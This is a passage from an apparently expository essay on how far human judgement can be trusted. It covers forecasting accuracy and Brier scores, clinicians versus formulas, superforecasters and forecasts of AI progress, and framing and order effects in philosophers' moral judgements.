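Judging people by whether they reach their goals, rather than by coherence, would not necessarily make them look more rational. *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?* (Polonioli, 2015) supports this standard but presents a good deal of evidence that people often fail to meet it. For instance, they misjudge their own abilities and are poor at telling when someone is lying.

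### What experiments could settle

Further research could resolve several of these disputes. Psychologists can find out what participants take "probable" to mean, and whether people who answer 80% to the cab problem have thought about accident rates. To learn whether incoherence harms people, they could teach a randomly chosen group to notice and correct inconsistencies in, say, their financial decisions, then compare the group's finances with other people's some years later. If a large study found no benefit, Gigerenzer's doubts about the value of coherence would be much better supported.

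No experiment could show whether a harmless inconsistency is still a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky would presumably still object to a man who assigns a 99% probability to both an event and its opposite, even if he were rich and happy. Experiments also cannot determine how much accuracy matters compared with wealth or good manners.

Once people have settled on a goal, experiments can show which ways of thinking achieve it. Psychology can therefore help to establish how people ought to think, contrary to the common view, described by Gigerenzer (2021), that this is a matter for philosophy alone. On many practical questions, people have already settled on a goal. A patient wants a correct diagnosis and a farmer wants a correct forecast, and Kahneman and Gigerenzer would both judge the doctor and the forecaster by how often they are right.

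## How accurate are experts and forecasters on hard questions?

Counting right and wrong answers is too crude for forecasts stated as probabilities. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 60% chance and one who gave it 95% both leaned the right way, but the second was much closer to the truth. Researchers therefore usually compare forecasters by a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible outcome, they take the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not) and square it. Then they add up the squares. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who calls an event 90% likely:

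- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Forecasters get the best score on average by stating exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely. If she says 80%, her expected score is 0.32. If she says 100% to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.4, because she believes there is a one in five chance that the event won't happen and she will score 2.

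A good score requires both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones, which statisticians call resolution. The forecaster described earlier, who gives rain a 30% chance every morning, averages 0.42. Suppose another forecaster in the same place says 60% on half of the mornings and 0% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group of days and none of the second. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she averages 0.24 because her resolution is better.

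### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists were testing the accuracy of professional judgement long before Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of making a prediction from information about a person. The clinical method is to think the case over informally, perhaps discussing it with colleagues, while the mechanical method is to apply a fixed procedure such as an equation.

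In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by statistical formulas. The predictions covered outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. According to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

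Later research confirmed the result in a milder form. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods, such as formulas, were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Mechanical methods are also usually cheaper.

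Inconsistency explains much of the difference. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study in which 29 clinicians judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new cases. The resulting models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

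This result is remarkable because each model was fitted only to its own clinician's judgements, including the mistakes. The main difference was that the model always gave the same answer to the same case. Clinicians might have departed from their usual weights because they noticed something special about a patient, but any such insights improved accuracy less than random variation reduced it. Kahneman and Klein think noise is the only plausible explanation for the result.

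Professionals can also differ widely in their judgments of the same case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the average of the two premiums, roughly the gap between $8,000 and $14,000. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. These errors do not cancel out, because the company may lose the customer if the premium is too high and lose money if it is too low.

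Professionals may not notice how inaccurate they are. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless as predictions. He remained just as confident about each new candidate, and later called this the illusion of validity.

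### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein began with much more impressive experts. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list and compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, which came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not fix it.

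Other researchers studied nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests showed them, but at first they could not explain how. Detailed interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out why their experts were so different, and found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. They accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse recognises that a baby is ill in much the same way as she recognises that a friend is tired. This can work only under two conditions:

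1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen.
2. The person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Larrick and Feiler likewise argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learn from experience only if the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate. Chess meets both conditions. So does poker, because better play wins more often in the long run even though luck affects each hand. Stock picking is too unpredictable, because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, people would already have bought it and driven up the price.

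Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

Even an expert may be skilled at only part of the job. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst may feel equally confident about both judgements, because people cannot tell from an intuition itself where it came from. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to judge an intuition by the environment and the expert's experience, not by how sure the expert feels. This is a problem for any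 method that, like Descartes', relies on recognising from the inside when one's mind is working properly.

Kahneman and Klein's conclusion resembles the ecological view, since in both the value of a judgement depends on the environment where people use it. The two views differ more about irregular environments, where Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better than people, because people are bad at detecting weak patterns and worse at using them consistently. Gigerenzer expects people to do well in these environments if they have a suitable simple rule.

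The research on clinicians partly supports both views. It fits Gigerenzer's claim that a method can ignore information and still predict better. But the clinicians were free to use a simple rule, and they either lacked a good one or did not stick to it. The rule that a customer is inactive after nine months without a purchase has the advantage that every manager who applies it gets the same answer.

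One weakness of Kahneman and Klein's account is that it can be hard to tell in advance whether an environment is regular enough. They admit that nobody knew the answer for world politics until the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested it.

### Political experts

As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he began to collect and check forecasts. Over about twenty years, 284 experts on politics and economics gave him tens of thousands of probability estimates, typically of whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

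The experts Tetlock studied were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers, and they did worse than crude rules that extended recent trends. Among the experts, those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, did better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big theory.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. They asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. But experts' failure to beat novices does not prove that nobody could do better. The experts might have been using poor methods, and the differences between foxes and hedgehogs suggest that method mattered. Political questions that run for months instead of years might also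 be easier.

### The Good Judgment Project

A forecasting tournament gives many people the same questions and scores them in the same way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recommend this method in *Forecasting Tournaments* as a fair way to find out who forecasts most accurately on which topics. In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. The most accurate group was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

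In its first two years, the project asked volunteers 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers could revise their forecasts until a question closed. More than 2,200 people began the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and the project paid them a small fixed sum regardless of accuracy.

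Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams that discussed the questions online. At the end of the first year they took the most accurate 2%, 60 people in all, named them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. The average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that were open for at least a month, were:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
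|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people who worked alone were only slightly more accurate in a question's first week than someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as these people were in the last week, when the answer was often nearly obvious. Teams also did better than individuals. In the first year, the project showed some people who worked alone a summary of others' predictions, and they were more accurate than isolated forecasters but less accurate than teams.

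If the superforecasters had just been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign of this, and Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that it did not happen in the following year either. This is good evidence of skill, but it does not show how much of their success came from selection. They all worked in elite teams, so there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters working alone. They also put in more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

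Some of the difference in accuracy came from the forecasters themselves. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, found that the better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Their skill was also surprisingly consistent over time.

Forecasters were well calibrated on the whole but too confident when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time early in the forecasting period and about 90% of the time near the end. The main problem was that people stated a certainty early and did not revise it.

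Forecasters who use good methods are still sometimes surprised. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams' forecasts may still have been reasonable, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

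### Training against bias

The project also ran a controlled test of whether training can teach people to avoid biases. The training took about 45 minutes and warned against base-rate neglect, overconfidence and the tendency to look only for evidence that confirms one's view. It taught people to start with how often similar events had happened and to average estimates from polls, models and experts. Among people who worked alone, the training lowered the average Brier score by 6–10%, depending on the year and the stage of the question.

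The benefit lasted through forecasting periods of eight to ten months. That is much longer than in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's study, where most people who learned Bayes' formula could no longer use it after five weeks. But the forecasters could reread the training material whenever they liked, and the benefit may have lasted because they kept practising and seeing their scores.

It is less clear how far the benefits of training extend. In the second year, training did not improve accuracy within teams in either the first or last week, perhaps because untrained members were already learning from one another. The project also tested people only on the kind of question it had trained them for, so the results do not show whether they became better at judging their own investments or medical risks. Because the course covered several biases at once, it is also hard to tell which part helped.

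An organisation can also change its procedure without training anyone. Klein recommends the premortem, in which members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. This lets people voice doubts they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Kahneman and Klein both like the method, but their case for it rests on an earlier finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, which does not establish that premortems lead to better decisions.

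### Combining forecasts

Averaging several people's judgements reduces noise if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose that nine people share a bias of 6 units, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 12. One person's mean squared error is 6² + 12², or 180. The average of all nine has the same bias but a third of the noise, so its mean squared error is 6² + 4², or 52. Adding more people would reduce the noise further, but the mean squared error would not fall below 36, because averaging does not remove a shared bias.

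The average of several probabilities can also be too cautious. Suppose three forecasters each start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then learns a different, unrelated fact that raises her estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew all three would multiply them by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, and give the event a 93% chance. If the forecasters had all learned the same fact from one newspaper article, the right estimate would still be 70%.

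The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, gave old forecasts less weight, and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's victories to these statistical methods together with training and teamwork.

### Forecasts of fast change

The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly concerned the next few months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity over much longer periods. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public.

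But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about things that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

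The largest surprises were about artificial intelligence. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

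The experts' better forecasts about AI don't show that they understood technology better in general, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. The four AI results are also not independent tests, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would probably have missed them all.

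More recent forecasts of AI progress show the same weakness. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast that AI would score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but the score had reached 94% by September.

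Specialists made some of the worst mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

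Todd thinks his forecasts were too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is usually sensible, because many bursts of unusual progress fade. One of the Good Judgment Project's courses for its volunteers even warned against predicting too much change. Similar caution helped forecasters on some questions about AI, as most correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

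Todd's results are limited evidence because he chose which forecasts to discuss and checked some of them before their deadlines. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains why checking early can mislead. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, a "yes" can be recorded as soon as the event happens, but a "no" can't be recorded until 2030. Anyone who counts only the settled questions will therefore find too many events that came early. On the forecasting site Metaculus, including 35 such events among 2,018 raised the share that happened by about 1.5 percentage points for given forecasts. Such a small shift could not explain a gap between 32% and 94%, but the bias might exaggerate how often forecasters were too slow.

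Another set of forecasts looks much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that survey respondents' median forecast for the score on the same set of hard mathematics problems at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most other tests, though they underestimated progress on one computer security test by 20 percentage points. The claim about "almost everyone" is therefore too strong, at least for forecasts about 2025.

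These results suggest that superforecasters' skill does not fully carry over to periods of fast change. They are good at starting from what has happened before and adjusting as news arrives. When the past becomes a poor guide, starting from it hurts their accuracy, and with a distant deadline, adjusting to news helps them less.

### Which questions people judge well

A person's profession is not a very good guide to how well they judge. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. Livestock judges assess an animal in front of them, while stockbrokers have to predict prices that change in response to what other people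 think.

Accuracy also depends on how far away the answer is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents, the implied probability is about 70%. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the last hour, but more than a month ahead they were too close to 50%. Calibration also varied by subject. A week before the result, a political contract that cost 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83%.

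Careful forecasters can be very accurate shortly before an event. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, compared its superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 American Senate races the day before the November 2026 elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, but the superforecasters would have been ahead either way. This is modest evidence that they are better than a market, because the company was scoring its own forecasters and they disagreed with the market about the likely winner in only one race. It is stronger evidence that both are accurate this close to an election.

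Large groups' forecasts can be well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were regularly too high or too low.

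Formulas like those that beat clinicians need many similar past cases, which world politics seldom provides. AI systems now make forecasts without a separate formula for each kind of question. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. People's advantage on such questions has almost disappeared, although four of the ten professionals still did better than every AI system.

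People's judgement is most trustworthy when the signs of what will happen are already visible, they have seen many similar cases and quickly learned how those ended, and things still work as they did then. A nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection has all of these advantages. Someone who forecasts whether a government will fall within three months has fewer, but she can look up how often governments fall, follow the news and compare her estimate with other people's. Someone who predicts what a new technology will do in twenty years can find few similar cases, and she will learn whether she was right too late to improve the forecast.

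## Can judgement be trusted where no answer comes back?

A prediction about technology in twenty years can eventually be checked, but no later event will show whether it is wrong to kill one stranger to save five. Much of ethics and philosophy is like this, so people who work on it lack the quick and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. Researchers cannot tell whether these people's answers are correct, but they can test whether the answers change with things that should make no difference.

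### Small errors in long arguments

Many philosophical arguments reach their conclusion through a series of steps, and one bad step is enough to ruin the proof. Suppose that an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a person would need to be about 99.5% sure of each step. People can easily overlook this when every step seems convincing. The people who bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row made a similar mistake.

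The 60% figure depends on the steps being independent. If they all rely on the same reading of one word, they may all be sound or all fail together, and the chance that all are sound could be as high as 95%. If no two of them could fail together, the chance would be only 50%. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Someone who thinks the conclusion has a 30% chance of being true if the argument fails should give it a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%.

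An engineer can test parts of a design before she relies on them. If testing led her to correct half the errors in a ten-step calculation like this one, the chance that every step was sound would rise to about 78%. A philosopher has fewer ways to test her reasoning, but she can look for separate arguments for the same conclusion. The American philosopher Charles Peirce compared good reasoning to a cable of many fibres rather than a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If three independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 94%. Such arguments are seldom fully independent, because the person who collects them usually wants them all to succeed.

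### Philosophers' judgements about moral cases

Some ethical arguments rest partly on judgements about imaginary cases. In a case called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Many people think pushing the hiker is worse than diverting the boxcar. Some philosophers explain the difference with the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which implies that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect.

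Experiments in the early 2000s suggested that ordinary people's judgements about such cases depend on irrelevant factors, including the order in which they read the cases. Some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on 324 philosophers and two larger comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. Among philosophers who read Push first, 73% rated the two cases as morally equal, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. Of those who read Push first, 46% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 62% of those who read Switch first.

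A larger study followed in 2015. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They also tested the effect of wording. One problem described a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them, while Program B had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Other participants read about the same two programs in terms of how many people would die. A similar problem concerned a nuclear accident. The shares who preferred the gamble in the first problem they read were:

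| Group | Options described as lives saved | Options described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The order of the boxcar cases mattered again. Across both groups, 24% of people rated Push and Switch as equal when they read Switch first, and 45% when they read Push first. Philosophers were not detectably less affected than the others, even those who said they were experts on these problems or had already formed a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect carefully and consider other ways of describing each case. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the effects were no smaller.

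One of the earlier results did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect about equally often whichever case came first (59% and 62%). This leaves only weak evidence that the order of cases changes philosophers' principles, although there is strong evidence that it changes their verdicts.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five biases in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they had published beforehand. In one case, a man could divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it would kill a fisherman. Some participants read that diverting the shark would result in "the five swimmers being saved", and others that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". The wording had a clear effect only on laypeople. In a version of the disease problem, it affected moral philosophers too. Over all five cases, the bias was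 somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither group showed a previously reported bias in which people judge their own actions differently from other people's.

The size of the effect in the disease problem may be misleading. Both programs save 200 people on average, so a philosopher might consider them equally good and let the wording break the tie. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may also read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make Program A better than its description in terms of deaths implies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem people read, but it did not. Framing effects on moral judgement also seem smaller in general. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* cites a meta-analysis in which the average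 effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Tie-breaking is a less plausible explanation for the boxcar results, because people could give the two cases the same rating. The order of the cases changed the verdict of at least a fifth of participants. If the order is as likely to push someone towards the right verdict as the wrong one, it alone makes about one verdict in ten wrong. An argument that relies on five such verdicts would then have about a 59% chance of being free of this kind of error.

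However, Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that philosophical inquiry involves several practices besides judging cases, so philosophers' claim to expertise can be partly defended. Someone no better than others at judging the boxcar cases may still be much better at spotting an invalid argument. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, accepts that philosophers know far more philosophy than laypeople, but concludes that special skill in judging cases by intuition is "largely a myth".

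### The bias blind spot

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* describes an international survey in which most of the participating philosophers believed that philosophers are better than others at both analysing and judging moral problems.

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin and her colleagues first reported it in 2002. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the research with 969 people in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021) and found the same tendency. Participants also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, such as procrastination, but this difference was smaller. One explanation is that people look for bias in their own thoughts and find none, because the processes that produce it are mostly unconscious, whereas they judge others more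 by their behaviour.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, examined 18 biases in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their own susceptibility at 4.20 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of the average participant at 4.73. The gap between the two ratings, known as the bias blind spot, was slightly larger in people with higher cognitive ability (a correlation of 0.20). This might be justified if they were less biased, and in the second experiment they were less prone to three of the six biases tested. But with one exception, people who thought they were especially resistant to a particular bias were not detectably less prone to it.

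Some of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask the question. They usually begin by telling participants that people show a certain bias, which gives participants more reason to rate others as biased than themselves. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested, so the blind spot may be smaller outside the laboratory. But the results give no reason to think that people can find their own biases by introspection.

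### Intelligence and one-sided reasoning

Myside bias is the tendency to look for and evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions. It matters a great deal on questions without feedback, because nothing forces people to notice that they have counted only the evidence on their side. More intelligent people are less prone to most of the biases psychologists have studied, but Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak report in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that the strength of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence.

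An open-minded attitude does not seem to help much either. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports several studies in which people who scored higher on tests of willingness to consider opposing views showed about as much myside bias as everyone else. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* compares myside bias with 15 differences between people, including how much they reflect before answering, and finds no reliable link with any of them. It mentions a suggestion that open-mindedness might reduce the bias only for weakly held beliefs.

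Dan Kahan and his colleagues went further and argued that skill with numbers can make people more one-sided. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, they asked participants to work out from a set of figures whether a treatment had an effect. People who were good with numbers did much better than the rest when the figures were about a skin cream. But when the same figures were about a ban on guns, people's answers followed their politics, and the gap between the two political sides was largest among those best with numbers.

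Later evidence for this stronger claim is weak. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports that people's politics biased their reading of the figures, but no more so among those who were good with numbers. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, more reflective people seemed slightly more partisan, but the result fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Intelligence gives little protection against one-sided reasoning, but it has not been shown to make such reasoning worse.

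### Reasoning with other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that such findings look bad for reason only because psychologists have misunderstood what it is for. In a 2011 paper and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade one another and judge other people's arguments. An advocate has no use for evidence against her own side, and she can start with a weak argument and improve it only if someone objects. But a listener who isn't careful is easily misled. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should reason lazily and one-sidedly when they produce arguments, and more carefully when they evaluate someone else's.

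In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others tested this with a trick. People solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. Later the experimenters showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from another participant. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer.

The theory's best-known support comes from Wason's card task, which most people fail when they work alone. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to 143 students. Only 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. At that individual rate, only about 40% of such groups would include anyone who could solve the task alone. Some groups must therefore have found the answer by arguing, rather than by following a member who could already solve it.

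This result may not carry over to ethics. A student who understands the card task can point to the 7 and ask what would follow if it had a vowel on the back, and the others can see that she is right. Nobody can demonstrate in this way that pushing the hiker is wrong. Discussion can still expose invalid inferences and factual mistakes in moral arguments. But philosophers have argued about the main questions of ethics for more than two thousand years without agreeing, so argument alone does not reliably produce agreement there, let alone truth.

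Groups can also do worse than their members would alone:

- *Members share the same opinion.* In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of people from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado to discuss climate change and other political issues. After talking to people like themselves, most groups held more extreme opinions and disagreed less among themselves.
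- *Each member knows something different.* Suppose that everyone on a committee knows a candidate's two weaknesses, but each of her four strengths is known to only one member. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so they may never find out that she is the best candidate. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when the information was divided in this way than when every member had all of it.
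- *Members hear one another too early.* If the first speaker is wrong and the others defer to her, their agreement adds almost no evidence.

Mercier and Sperber can explain the first of these failures, because people who agree have no reason to criticise one another's arguments. Their claim about evolution is harder to test. People might be better at finding flaws in other people's arguments because they have no stake in them, whatever reasoning evolved to do. The advice to seek out people who disagree does not depend on their claim about evolution.

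### Does the case against reason defeat itself?

Psychologists used reason to collect and interpret the evidence that people reason badly. If human reasoning is unreliable, their conclusion may seem untrustworthy too.

This objection succeeds against global distrust, the view that no human reasoning deserves any trust. Anyone who holds this view because of the experiments must trust the reasoning from the results to that conclusion. But refuting the argument for global distrust does not prove that reason is reliable. Anyone who tried to prove that by reasoning would face the same difficulty as Descartes in the Cartesian circle.

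Local distrust, which covers only particular kinds of judgement, avoids this problem. In the Linda experiments, Tversky and Kahneman doubted people's habit of judging probability by resemblance. They showed that the habit leads to mistakes by counting answers and applying a rule that follows from simple arithmetic, without relying on resemblance themselves. Likewise, a person can use a ruler to discover that her eyes misled her about a line's length, even though she needs her eyes to read the ruler.

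Local distrust can apply to psychologists too. If experienced researchers put too much faith in small samples, their results from small samples deserve less confidence. This is a reason to repeat the experiments with more people, as psychologists have done with many of them.

The same issue arises in philosophy. Horvath discusses the objection that the experimental attack on intuition is self-defeating, because it depends on principles about knowledge that philosophers justify by intuitions about cases. Some experimental philosophers reply that they distrust only intuitions about far-fetched cases, but it is hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between those and ordinary cases. Horvath suggests that they could instead identify the judgements they distrust by how philosophers use them, for example to prove what is possible or necessary, which people rarely do with everyday judgements. He considers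 the debate unresolved.

Distrust of particular kinds of judgement can spread if a person keeps finding new kinds to doubt. But each new doubt needs evidence, and she must trust some of her reasoning to assess that evidence.

### Evidence of one's own unreliability

The philosopher David Christensen has discussed cases like that of a doctor who works out a drug dose at the end of a long night and feels almost certain of her answer. She then learns that doctors who have been awake this long get such calculations right only 60% of the time. It would be reckless to give the dose without checking it, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient or the drug. Philosophers call information like the 60% figure higher-order evidence, because it is evidence about how well a person has judged her other evidence.

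Under a simple rule, her confidence should fall to match how reliable people are when they reason in her circumstances, which here is 60%. Following this rule would usually make her better calibrated, but there are several objections to following it in every case.

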